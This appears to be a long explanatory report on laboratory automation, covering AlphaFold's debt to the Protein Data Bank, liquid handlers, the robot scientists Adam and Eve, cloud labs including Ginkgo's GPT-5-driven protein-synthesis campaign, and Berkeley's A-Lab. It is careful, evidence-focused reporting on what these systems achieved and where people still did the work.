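Michalska and Joachimiak credit the unusual structures from structural genomics programmes with helping to train systems like AlphaFold, though Joachimiak led a PSI centre and so has an interest in that conclusion. These programmes contributed over 14,000 structures worldwide, a minority of the archive. Most of the training data came from ordinary laboratories, including the kind that Petsko wanted to fund. The programmes' defenders were right that the structures would become more useful with time, but the critics' complaint about the models available at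 the time was also fair.

*Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated that repeating the nearly 90,000 structures then in the archive might cost $1 billion to $10 billion, even with high-throughput methods. AlphaFold could draw on all that work because it was public and in one format. Automated experiments can likewise reduce the need for later ones if many laboratories measure the same kind of thing and share comparable results. A laboratory that tunes one recipe on its own equipment and keeps the data private gives others little to learn from. What laboratories record also limits what a model can learn. AlphaFold learned what proteins look like from the finished structures in the PDB, but not how to crystallise them.

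### What AlphaFold cannot settle

Biologists can now start with a predicted structure for almost any protein, where they once needed an experiment or went without. The number of experiments has not fallen, though. Crystallographers have deposited about 10,000 structures a year since 2015, and cryo-EM deposits are still rising. Most of the predicted structures are ones that nobody was going to measure, and prediction has changed what experimenters work on.

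Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) argue in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that AlphaFold's predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them. Subramaniam and colleagues reached the same conclusion in June 2026, when AlphaFold 3 was in wide use. A model can disagree with high-quality crystal data, and either the model or the crystal may differ from the protein's shape in the body. AI can also generate many plausible models of the same protein, and researchers still have to find out which are right.

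Many proteins also change shape as they work. Microscopists imaged the enzyme ATP synthase inside mitochondria and identified six main positions of its rotating part. Drug designers still use cryo-EM to confirm how a candidate molecule binds to its target. Even a perfect structure may not show what a protein does, so biologists must test its function in cells or with purified molecules.

Better predictions will require more measurements. Subramaniam and colleagues say cryo-EM needs much higher throughput to supply the very large datasets for training more accurate models, and they are unsure whether it can speed up enough in the coming decade.

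## Liquid handlers and the robot scientists Adam and Eve

Much of automated biology depends on liquid handlers, including preparing DNA for sequencing and setting up crystallisation trials. Most biological experiments begin by combining small amounts of liquid, such as cells and a nutrient or an enzyme and a possible drug, so one machine can serve many kinds of experiment. From 2004, a group led by the computer scientist Ross King connected liquid handlers to software that formed hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, and called these systems robot scientists.

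### How liquid handlers work

Most liquid handlers work like a person with a pipette. A piston draws liquid into a disposable plastic tip, an arm carries the tip to another container, and the piston pushes the liquid out. Some machines move a single tip and others as many as 384 at once.

A bulk dispenser instead pumps one liquid through tubing to a row of nozzles. It can add that liquid to a whole plate in seconds, but switching liquids means flushing the tubing.

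Acoustic dispensers move liquid with sound, so they need no tips or nozzles. A pulse from below throws a droplet, typically of 2.5 nanolitres, from the liquid's surface up to an inverted plate. The machine fires hundreds of droplets a second to build up larger doses. Large drug companies use acoustic dispensers, as does the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in its cloud lab.

These are rough figures for well-maintained machines and liquids that suit them:

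| Method | Typical volume per well | Typical variation between repeats | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 1 to 1,000 microlitres | About 1% for large volumes, 5 to 10% near the minimum | Moving many different liquids |
| Bulk dispensing | 1 microlitre to a few millilitres | 2 to 10%, worst at small volumes | Adding one liquid to every well |
| Acoustic | 2.5 nanolitres to a few microlitres | Up to about 8% | Adding tiny doses of many compounds |

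Viscous liquids, such as glycerol solutions, cause much larger errors because they flow slowly. If the tip leaves the liquid too soon, it carries less than the full dose, and when it empties, a film stays on its walls. Technicians compensate by slowing the piston and keeping separate settings for each liquid.

Evaporation matters more as volumes shrink. Losing a tenth of a microlitre hardly affects a 100-microlitre reaction, but it makes a one-microlitre reaction 11% more concentrated. Wells at the edge of a plate usually dry out fastest, and an analyst can mistake the resulting difference for a real effect.

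Precipitation is a common problem in drug screening. Laboratories usually store compounds in the solvent DMSO, and some compounds turn solid when mixed with water. Cells then receive less than the intended dose, and the particles can block a nozzle or disturb an optical measurement.

Dead volume is liquid that a machine needs in its tubing or containers but cannot deliver. A dead volume of five millilitres costs almost nothing if the liquid is salt water, but may be more than the laboratory's whole supply of a scarce protein.

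In all these cases, the machine may complete its programmed movements and log a successful transfer. Laboratories look for errors by weighing test plates, dispensing dyes and including control wells with known results.

### Why the microplate standard matters

Microplates once varied in size between manufacturers, but the Society for Biomolecular Screening began to standardise them in the mid-1990s. A standard plate measures about 128 by 86 millimetres, whether it has 96, 384 or 1,536 wells. The wells are 9 millimetres apart in a 96-well plate, 4.5 in a 384-well plate and 2.25 in a 1,536-well plate. A head with 96 tips can therefore fill a 384-well plate in four moves. A typical reaction uses 100 to 200 microlitres in a 96-well plate but only 5 to 10 in a 1,536-well plate.

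Because the plates have a fixed shape, a simple robot arm can carry them between machines from different companies. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) lists equipment from eight manufacturers among Adam's parts. Adam's arms did not need to recognise or grasp unfamiliar objects, because every sample travelled in the same kind of container. But the plate standard does not cover software, so someone still has to make the instruments communicate.

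### High-throughput screening

Drug companies were the main users of this equipment. In high-throughput screening, machines run a test, called an assay, on every compound in a large collection, or library, to find those with a desired effect, such as blocking an enzyme. A library may hold tens of thousands to millions of compounds, and a large screening system can test 10,000 to 100,000 a day. If each 384-well plate holds 320 compounds and 64 controls, a million compounds fill 3,125 plates, which take about ten days to test at the faster rate.

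The first pass usually tests each compound once, at a single dose. If one compound in a thousand works and the assay gives a false positive for 1% of the rest, a million compounds will produce about 1,000 real hits and 10,000 false ones. The laboratory therefore retests the hits several times at different doses. Chemists use the confirmed hits to design better compounds.

Screening is highly automated, but it is not a closed loop, because the machines work through a fixed list.

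### The 2004 robot scientist

King's group first closed the loop on a small problem with a known answer. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes a set-up with a liquid handler, a plate reader and three computers. The task was to work out which yeast genes produce the enzymes that make three amino acids.

Biologists have collections of yeast strains that each lack one gene. If the missing gene codes for an essential enzyme, the strain cannot grow unless it receives a substance that the cell would normally make after the blocked step. Biologists can therefore locate the block by finding which substances restore growth. The group wrote the known reactions as logical rules so that the software could predict whether a strain would grow under given conditions.

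The software started with a set of hypotheses about the missing gene, each with a probability. It then looked for the experiment that would lead to a single remaining hypothesis at the lowest expected cost:

Expected cost ≈ C + M × [p × J(yes) + (1 − p) × J(no)]

C is the price of the chemicals for the experiment being considered, and M is the average price of the other available experiments. The probability that the yeast will grow is p, which the software calculates by adding the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. J(yes) and J(no) are estimates of how many more experiments it will take to find the correct hypothesis if the yeast grows and if it doesn't.

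Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and M is £10. A £12 experiment that splits them two and two always leaves one more experiment to do, so its expected cost is £22. A £10 experiment that separates one hypothesis from the other three has a one-in-four chance of leaving a single hypothesis. Otherwise three remain, and the formula counts two more experiments. Its expected cost is 10 + 10 × (0.75 × 2), or £25, so the software chooses the £12 experiment.

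This strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, according to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). It also did as well as the best people who tried the task. But a technician had to move plates in and out of the incubators, and contamination contributed to noise of about 25% in the growth results.

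### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Adam, which the group commissioned in late 2005 for about £450,000, was a much larger system. Inside a transparent enclosure with filtered air, three robot arms carried plates between a freezer, liquid handlers, incubators and plate readers. Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. Its model of yeast covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use.

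The group used it to search for the genes behind orphan enzymes. In this project, the term meant enzymes thought to be at work in yeast although nobody had identified their genes. The *Supporting Online Material* that the group published with Adam's results explains how the software formed its hypotheses:

1. It searched the model for reactions whose enzymes had no known gene, and worked out which of these reactions affected growth.
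2. It looked in a database for genes that produce the same enzymes in other organisms.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Similar genes often have a common ancestor and may have kept its function.
4. It proposed each match as a possible gene for the enzyme.

One orphan was 2-aminoadipate transaminase, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. The database contained a rat gene for this enzyme, and the software found three similar yeast genes.

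To choose experiments, the software looked for metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme and checked which ones the laboratory had. If a hypothesis was right, adding such a metabolite should affect growth differently in a strain without the gene than in normal yeast. Adam therefore grew both strains with and without the metabolite, repeating each of the four combinations 24 times on a 96-well plate. It needed so many repeats because the differences were small, as biologists had already found most genes whose loss has an obvious effect. A plate reader measured the cloudiness of each well at least every half hour, and statistical software compared the growth curves.

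Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, using 26,495 growth curves. The experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Six more were already known but missing from Adam's database, so they served as an unplanned test of the method, although Adam's evidence for one of them was weak. Another hypothesis lacked statistical support, and the last was probably wrong. Its gene was already known to help regulate other enzymes, which could explain the changes in growth, but Adam's model did not include regulation.

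The group tested the three transaminase genes by hand, purifying the proteins and confirming that all three carried out the reaction. One of the three was among the six known cases, so these tests directly confirmed only two of the 12 new findings, and the other ten rested on indirect evidence from growth. King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that two years after publication he knew of no attempt by outside scientists to reproduce the results.

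People also did much of the intellectual preparation. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its biologists helped build the yeast model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. Once Adam was running, technicians restocked it, removed waste and dealt with frequent breakdowns. It could run unattended for a few days, but the group advised keeping a technician nearby.

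### Eve and drug screening

King's group commissioned Eve in 2009 to look for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) report in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* that Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day.

For each assay, researchers replaced a yeast gene with the equivalent gene from a parasite in one strain and from humans in another. Eve grew the strains together, each with its own fluorescent colour, and looked for compounds that slowed the strain with the parasite gene but not the one with the human gene. A compound that was poisonous to yeast in general would slow both. Each assay took about one person-month to engineer and cost around $15,000.

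Eve could screen a compound library in the usual way and retest the hits. It could also fit a model that predicted a compound's effect from its chemical structure, and use it to choose compounds with high predicted activity or high uncertainty, much as a Bayesian optimiser does. In a full trial of this loop, Eve screened 4,800 compounds, then tested 96 selected compounds in each of three rounds. People still had to start some of the programs between steps.

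To find out whether the loop saved money, Williams and colleagues used results from a complete screen of 14,400 compounds to simulate Eve testing only some of them. They counted the savings on untested compounds, then subtracted the value of missed hits and the cost of the extra rounds. In their example, testing between a third and a half of the library was the best policy. They expect greater savings for larger libraries and more expensive compounds.

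Eve made its best-known finding without the loop, by screening every compound in a library of about 1,600 drugs, which the group considered too small for selective testing. The screen showed that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits DHFR, an enzyme in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. In separate enzyme tests, the parasite's DHFR was about 1,000 times as sensitive to the compound as the human version. Scientists already knew that TNP-470 acted against another malaria parasite through a different enzyme, so Eve's finding added a target.

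### The 2026 Chalmers system

On 30 September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that King and his colleagues there had added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. In the announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) calls the result a closed-loop AI laboratory. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the work in their paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*.

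The 1,933 hypotheses came from a logic program and a statistical model, not from the language model. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and the statistical model linked these patterns to measurements of amino acids in thousands of strains that each lacked one gene. One pattern, for instance, associated poor resistance to lithium with low levels of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that adding arginine would protect the cells.

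The system ranked the hypotheses by the strength of the statistical link. For each hypothesis selected, agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model now long out of date, drafted several experimental plans, picked the best and translated it into a machine-readable form. A liquid handler prepared the plate, and Eve grew the yeast for 20 hours while tracking its growth. Other machines then extracted the cells' contents and measured them by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules largely by their mass. Each experiment also included a control nutrient to check that any effect was specific to the nutrient being tested.

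Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses. The effect on growth went in the predicted direction for three, in the opposite direction for three, and was unclear for the other three, including the one about lithium. Only one result matched every part of its prediction. In that experiment, added arginine built up inside the cells and made caffeine more harmful to them, and the control nutrient had a smaller effect. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, as predicted, but did not build up in the cells, so the proposed mechanism was probably wrong.

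The paper has one example of a result leading to a new experiment. After a prediction about formic acid failed, the software analysed the cells' chemistry and ranked the metabolites that might affect resistance. The system tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one in stock, and found that it partly protected the yeast. However, formic acid and aminoadipate are each highly toxic alone, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret. The system also checked one hypothesis against data it had already collected, so it did not need to run a new experiment.

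People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, and transferred files between computers that were not networked. They also reviewed every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that nobody needed to contribute ideas once the team had set the system's scope, but that scope was narrow. Every experiment tested how a nutrient changed yeast's response to a stress.

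### What the closed loop added

All these systems could run experiments and interpret the results with little human thought in between. The benefit depended on the number of possible experiments. At its rated speed, Eve could screen its library of 14,400 compounds in less than two days. Selective testing used fewer compounds but may not have saved any time, because each round had to wait for the previous round's yeast to grow.

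Adam faced a much larger space of possible experiments. King and colleagues calculated that testing 6,000 gene deletions with every pairing of 500 metabolites would take 1.5 billion experiments. At 1,000 a day, these would take over 4,000 years, so something has to narrow the choice. For the orphan enzymes, however, most of the narrowing came from the biological model and the gene database before any experiment began. The group demonstrated repeated cycles of experiments separately, by having Adam solve the 2004 problem again. The hundredfold saving over random choice also comes from that small problem, in which the right answer was always among the hypotheses.

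### Why few biologists followed

King regards Eve as the origin of the modern self-driving laboratory, but the idea spread mainly in chemistry and materials science. Biological examples in the review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* include a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme assay after testing 7% of the possible combinations, and a 2022 system that searched for better ways to grow retinal cells. Unlike Adam, which tested explanations, both systems improved a procedure.

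Adam's approach was hard to copy partly because few organisms are as convenient to study as yeast. Yeast grows quickly, biologists have removed its genes one at a time, and decades of research have produced a model of it detailed enough for software to reason with. King's own group was still using yeast in 2026.

The slow pace of biological experiments also reduces the benefit of a loop. In 2005 King and colleagues planned to apply the same ideas to chemical reactions controlled by lasers, where an experiment takes about a second, compared with 24 hours for yeast. A laboratory that waits days for each result gains more from running many experiments in parallel, and a person has plenty of time to choose the next batch.

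Cost was another obstacle, as Sparkes and colleagues did not consider their robot scientists cost-effective compared with people, given the price of equipment, training and maintenance. Biologists could get much of the benefit by automating only the physical work. Biofoundries (automated facilities for engineering organisms) and cloud labs both carry out instructions from a human operator, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*.

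Language models have lowered one of these barriers. Brunnsåker and colleagues found that using these models sped up the system's development, since programming fixed rules for the same steps would have taken time and expertise. The team also thinks more specialised robotics or a better laboratory layout could eliminate the remaining plate-carrying, so this work does not seem to require a general-purpose robot. But the experiments remain costly. The software generated 1,933 hypotheses, and the team reported new experiments on only seven of them, plus the one on aminoadipate that followed from those seven.

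## Cloud labs: Emerald, Strateos and GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

King's group had to buy, program and maintain its own robot scientists, which few laboratories could afford. A cloud lab spreads these costs over many users. It is an automated laboratory that runs experiments its users specify remotely through software, so researchers can use instruments without owning them.

In an ordinary cloud lab, users still decide what to test. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which a language model, GPT-5, made those decisions, turning a cloud lab into an SDL.

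### How a cloud lab works

A user ships samples to the facility and writes the experiment as code or enters it in a web application. A cloud-lab protocol has to specify details that the methods section of a journal article might leave out, such as which machine mixes the samples, how fast and for how long. The facility's software tracks supplies and schedules the work alongside other users' experiments. When the run ends, the user receives the data with a record of the machine settings and chemicals. The user can repeat the experiment with one condition changed by editing the code and resubmitting it.

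People may still do much of the physical work in a cloud lab. At Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the first companies in the field, human operators follow instructions from software. Operators in such facilities do the job that a general-purpose robot would do, setting up the instruments and carrying samples between them. They are part of the reason a cloud lab can offer so many kinds of experiment, because they can handle hundreds of different bottles, tubes and plates, whereas a work cell usually needs all its samples in similar containers.

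The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* describes three groups of users: start-ups that could not afford the equipment, drug companies running large automated campaigns, and universities teaching students. Users can queue several experiments to run overnight and don't have to set up or clean the equipment. Emerald co-founder Brian Frezza told The Guardian in 2022 that the company's most experienced users each do the work of ten scientists in a traditional laboratory, though this is his estimate rather than a measurement.

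Remote access could also help someone without a laboratory do dangerous work. Filippa Lentzos, an expert on biological risk, has warned that deliberate harm is becoming easier to cause. Cloud-lab companies reply that they review every scheduled experiment and that their detailed records make misuse easier to detect than in an ordinary laboratory.

### Emerald and Carnegie Mellon

Emerald began in 2010 as a company developing antiviral drugs. Its founders, Frezza and D.J. Kleinbaum, were frustrated by instruments from different manufacturers that produced data in different formats, so they wrote software to control the instruments and store all the results. In 2014 they began selling access to the laboratory, and two years later the cloud lab and the drug company separated.

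The cloud lab started with 40 types of instrument and had more than 150 by 2020. Smith and Hou, who both worked for the company, put the number at over 200 in *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*. Emerald was still inviting new users in 2026. It long operated from South San Francisco, but its *Legal* page now gives an address in Austin, Texas.

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Frezza had studied, decided to build a cloud lab on Emerald's platform. Castellanos (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the university would pay for the $40 million project, which was to have about 200 types of machine and be complete by the summer of 2022. It took longer than planned, and when visitors toured the laboratory in November 2023, the university was still saying that researchers would have access to it in the future. Strada, a contractor, later described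 the university as now home to the first academic cloud lab in *Revolutionizing Research Through Automation at the CMU Cloud Lab*. It is not yet clear how much the laboratory has sped up research there.

### Strateos moves into its customers' buildings

Strateos, the other early company, relied more on robots. Its predecessor Transcriptic, founded in 2012, ran a robotic laboratory for tasks such as copying pieces of DNA. According to the timeline in Strateos' *News and Media*, Transcriptic merged with 3Scan to form Strateos in 2019. In 2020 Strateos and the drug company Eli Lilly opened a remote-controlled laboratory, and in 2021 Strateos raised $56 million from investors.

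At that point it had two laboratories in California, with 25 automation modules and more than 200 instruments, according to Bio-IT World's *Strateos Makes Cloud Lab Software Available to In-House Labs* (2021). It had also begun to sell its software to companies that wanted to automate their own laboratories. In April 2023 Strateos announced that it would reorganise to focus on designing and installing cloud labs at customers' sites. The company said it was responding to growing demand for such laboratories, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023). A company giving up an unprofitable service might offer the same explanation, so the announcement alone does not show whether the shared laboratories had covered their costs.

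The economics make the change plausible, though. Sharing saves the most money when each user needs an instrument only occasionally. A large drug company can keep its own instruments busy, and having them on site avoids the delay of shipping samples and keeps its materials in the building. Start-ups gain more from sharing but have less to spend. An on-site cloud lab still lets employees run experiments remotely, but one customer has to pay for all of it.

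### Ginkgo's instrument carts

Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston consists of what the company calls reconfigurable automation carts. Each cart holds one instrument, such as a liquid handler, centrifuge, incubator or plate reader, and a robot arm that loads and unloads microplates. A track carries the plates from cart to cart. Ginkgo's orchestration software, Catalyst, runs many experiments on the same carts at once and collects the data.

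Staff can combine the carts differently for different kinds of work. The arms still count as purpose-built automation, and someone has to write a protocol for each new kind of experiment.

### The task given to GPT-5

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A technician breaks cells open to obtain their contents, called the lysate. The lysate makes the protein that a piece of DNA codes for when it is mixed with that DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The method is fast, but the ingredients interact, so improving the recipe takes many experiments.

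Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, asked GPT-5, a model released in August 2025 and since superseded, to find a cheaper recipe. The benchmark was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), whose glow lets a plate reader measure how much of it each well contains. The aim was to minimise the specific cost, which is the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein:

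Specific cost = ingredient cost per litre of mixture ÷ titre

The titre is the grams of protein made per litre. A recipe can therefore improve by using cheaper ingredients or by making more protein from the same ones. The best published recipe, from Olsen and colleagues in August 2025, cost $1,676 per litre and made about 2.4 grams of protein per litre, which works out at $698 per gram. None of these costs include labour or machine time.

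### From a design to a measurement

GPT-5 designed one 384-well plate at a time, as a structured file listing the ingredients for each reaction. Each plate held 78 recipes, each repeated in four wells. The other 72 wells held controls and known amounts of sfGFP used to calibrate the measurements.

Before any plate went to the laboratory, a program checked its design file against a schema, a set of rules that a valid design must meet. The team wrote the schema with Pydantic, a common Python tool for checking data. It covered the plate layout, controls, number of repeats, ingredients in stock and volumes the machines could deliver. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. Other software then fed the valid designs into Catalyst protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.

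A typical plate went through these steps:

1. A bulk dispenser added 2 microlitres of a base mixture of salts, buffer and amino acids to each well.
2. An acoustic dispenser added the ingredients that varied between recipes, in a space of 11 microlitres.
3. A liquid handler added 2 microlitres of DNA solution.
4. The bulk dispenser added 5 microlitres of lysate, which brought the reaction to 20 microlitres.
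5. An incubator kept the plate at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
6. The machines diluted the reactions and measured their glow, and software converted the readings into titres for GPT-5.

When other users' work delayed these plates, incubation could last up to 30 hours, which might itself affect the result. From the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so it could take them into account.

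### Six rounds in six months

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from Step 0, in which GPT-5 had no earlier results or example recipes.

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 relied on its training alone |
| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, computer, Olsen paper, fuller data, better lysate and DNA |
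| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by a grade for GPT-5's reasoning |

The plates add up to 480, matching Smith and colleagues' total for the six rounds. They report 29,527 recipes, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. For the whole project, they give larger totals of over 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these larger totals for the six rounds alone. The extra 100 or so plates may have been tests or repeats, but neither account explains them. The smaller totals are the safer measure of the closed loop because they have a breakdown by round.

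GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries explaining its analysis and its next designs. In *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls seeing the first of them as a "really wild moment". Early entries noted that repeats of the same recipe on a plate could vary by more than 40%. Staff then diluted some stock solutions so that the acoustic dispenser could measure them more accurately, reformulated others that were forming solids, and tested these changes by hand. Typical variation fell to 17%.

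The entries also contained so many suggestions for new ingredients that the team asked GPT-5 to rank them, then bought the ingredients that were for sale. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 requested were not for sale. It used the new ingredients sparingly at first, but several ended up in the best recipes.

Each reaction took about a day, but a round took a month on average, so the reactions account for little of the six months. Much of the remaining time probably went to preparing materials, improving the process and waiting for machines that other users also needed. The last three rounds went faster, with 238 plates in two months, or about four a day. A large drug-screening system can process about 300 plates a day, although its plates are usually simpler to fill.

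### A cheaper recipe

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of sfGFP, 40% less than Olsen and colleagues' $698. Its titre was 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39, an increase of 27%. These figures come from reactions that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, not from the robots' 384-well plates. The table compares the published recipe with two of the new ones:

| Recipe | Cost per gram, tubes | Titre, tubes | Titre, 96-well plates | Titre, 384-well plates |
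|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | $698 | 2.39 g/L | not given | about 0.25 g/L |
| Cheapest new recipe | $422 | 3.04 g/L | 0.66 g/L | 0.29 g/L |
| Most consistent new recipe | $430 | 3.04 g/L | 1.52 g/L | 0.72 g/L |

Reactions in tubes make more protein, probably because they get more oxygen. Liquid in a tube has about five times as much surface per unit volume as liquid in a small well. The robots could test thousands of recipes in small wells, but the results only imperfectly predicted performance in tubes. Of the six finalists that Smith and colleagues list, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest titre in the 384-well plates, so the manual tests were essential to finding it.

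The most consistent recipe may be more useful to other automated laboratories. In 384-well plates, its titre was nearly three times that of the published recipe. However, its titre varied widely between repeats (mean 0.72, standard deviation 0.38), and Smith and colleagues estimated the published recipe's titre from a graph in the earlier paper.

GPT-5 also looked for patterns in the results. In Step 5, recipes with spermidine, a cheap compound that may stabilise DNA and RNA, had a median titre of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But the recipes also differed in other ingredients, so spermidine may not have caused the increase. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations plausible but think they need further experiments.

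### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the cheapest recipe costs about $1,283 per litre, some $393 less than the published one. About $328 of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. The other ingredients account for only about $65, based on Smith and colleagues' figures. Lysate fell from 30% to 25% of the mixture, and DNA concentration fell by about two-fifths. The team's standard protocol set both amounts, so much of the saving per litre did not depend on GPT-5's choice of ingredients.

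GPT-5 did have to find recipes that made plenty of protein with the smaller amounts. But staff improved how they prepared the lysate and switched to a different DNA design after Step 2. Costs fell and titres rose sharply in Step 3, when the model also gained internet access, data-analysis tools, fuller experimental records and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

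Smith and colleagues took the $698 and 2.39 grams per litre from the earlier paper instead of making that recipe with their own lysate and DNA, which would have allowed a direct comparison. The costs are comparable because they used the same unit prices, but some of the difference in titre could come from the quality of the lysate or from how each laboratory ran the reactions. They also did not run a Bayesian optimiser or random search on the same number of plates. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 could run a successful campaign, but not that it chose better than a simpler method would have.

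There is better evidence that GPT-5 understood the chemistry. Before it received Olsen and colleagues' paper, it identified the nucleotides that carry energy and form RNA as a major expense. It suggested replacing them with cheaper precursors, and also proposed ribose and potassium phosphate. All of these were important in the published recipe. The final recipes beat the one in the paper, so GPT-5 did more than copy it.

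GPT-5 also made few serious design mistakes in the work that reached the laboratory, where only two of the 480 plates were badly designed. In one, GPT-5 tried to get round the fixed amount of base mixture to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with glucose and ribose as its only variable ingredients, and the reactions made no protein. The schema had already rejected other designs, so the low error rate reflects both GPT-5 and the schema.

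Another attempt at quality control was less successful. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a principal investigator and scored the designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving after the team stopped using the scores.

The recipe may not work equally well for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalist recipes on twelve others. Six appeared in visible amounts on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the main result covers only one protein and one cell-free system.

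### The staff behind the loop

Smith and colleagues write that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. This took substantial work. To make the lysate, staff grew *E. coli* in five-litre vessels, washed and froze the cells, broke them open and spun out the debris. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. Smith and colleagues credit eight people with preparing lysate, five with preparing stock solutions, and eight with loading the machines and doing the manual experiments. Six monitored the laboratory remotely, and two wrote the Catalyst protocols. Some people did more than one job, and the list of contributions does not include the hours each job took.

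Smith and colleagues argue that ingredients and consumables, not staff, are the main cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. Large batches contribute to this, because one batch of lysate can supply thousands of reactions. All the paper's authors were current or former employees of Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded the work.

The team did not let GPT-5 write machine protocols because it wanted the model to work on the recipe rather than debug equipment. This probably made the campaign more reliable, but it also meant that the model could not change the kind of experiment. Staff had to buy and prepare any ingredient the model proposed, and they had to improve the lysate when it limited the results.

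### Ginkgo's expansion in 2026

Ginkgo has since expanded its Boston cloud lab, Nebula. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) described Nebula as the largest autonomous laboratory in the world, with more than 100 robots that can run around the clock and new protocols added every week. These are the company's own claims, and the number of robots does not show how many useful experiments they complete. In October, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that its cell-imaging instrument would join the system. Imaging extends the lab beyond tests that give a single reading per well.

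Like Strateos, Ginkgo builds laboratories for other organisations. It says it has begun work on a $47 million laboratory with 97 instruments at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. That comes to about $485,000 per instrument. Caltech, Northwestern University and the University of Maryland have also commissioned laboratories from Ginkgo.

Public money is paying for much of this growth. The US National Science Foundation is giving 20 teams a total of $380 million over four years to create a national network of cloud labs. NSF says the labs will cover fields from biology to metals and electronics, and that researchers will be able to program and run experiments remotely. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million, partly to standardise the labs' data. If that works, researchers and AI systems will be able to reuse the results, as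 AlphaFold's developers reused the Protein Data Bank.

Ginkgo's finances are less encouraging. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $20 million, down 48% from a year earlier, and it lost $57 million on continuing operations. The company blames the fall mainly on cutting back programmes in a restructuring. It reports its operations as a single business, so its accounts don't show whether the cloud lab covers its costs. Ginkgo had $302 million in cash and securities at the end of June and expected to use $125 million to $150 million over the year. At that rate, it has a little over two years to become profitable or raise more money.

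## Berkeley's A-Lab: autonomous synthesis of inorganic powders

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California automates solid-state synthesis, in which chemists mix dry powders and bake them, often at around 1,000°C, until they react. Many battery materials and ceramics are made this way. King's robot scientists and Ginkgo's cloud lab, by contrast, do their experiments in liquids.

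The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs the A-Lab. Work on it began in 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023). Yan Zeng and ten students and postdocs spent a little over a year building it, and it started operating in February 2023. That November, the team reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026, and the results below are the corrected ones unless stated otherwise.

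### Why powders are harder to automate than liquids

Pumps and valves can dispense most liquids, but powders differ in density, particle size, hardness and how easily they flow or pack together, so a dispenser that works with one powder may clog with another. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a later A-Lab project, lists several precursors (starting powders) that needed milling before the machine could dispense them. Lithium carbonate, for example, had to be ground for five minutes with a mortar and pestle. The team gave up on six other precursors because the powders absorbed too much water from the air or raised safety concerns.

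Solid grains also react only where they touch, whereas dissolved molecules mix freely, so a laboratory has to grind and mix powders thoroughly. After heating, the product may be stuck to its container, and a robot has to break it up before measuring it. Some of Walters and colleagues' samples came out of the furnace liquid or like clay, and the robots could not handle them.

In return, solid-state synthesis makes several grams at a time, enough to test in a device, and manufacturers can scale it up.

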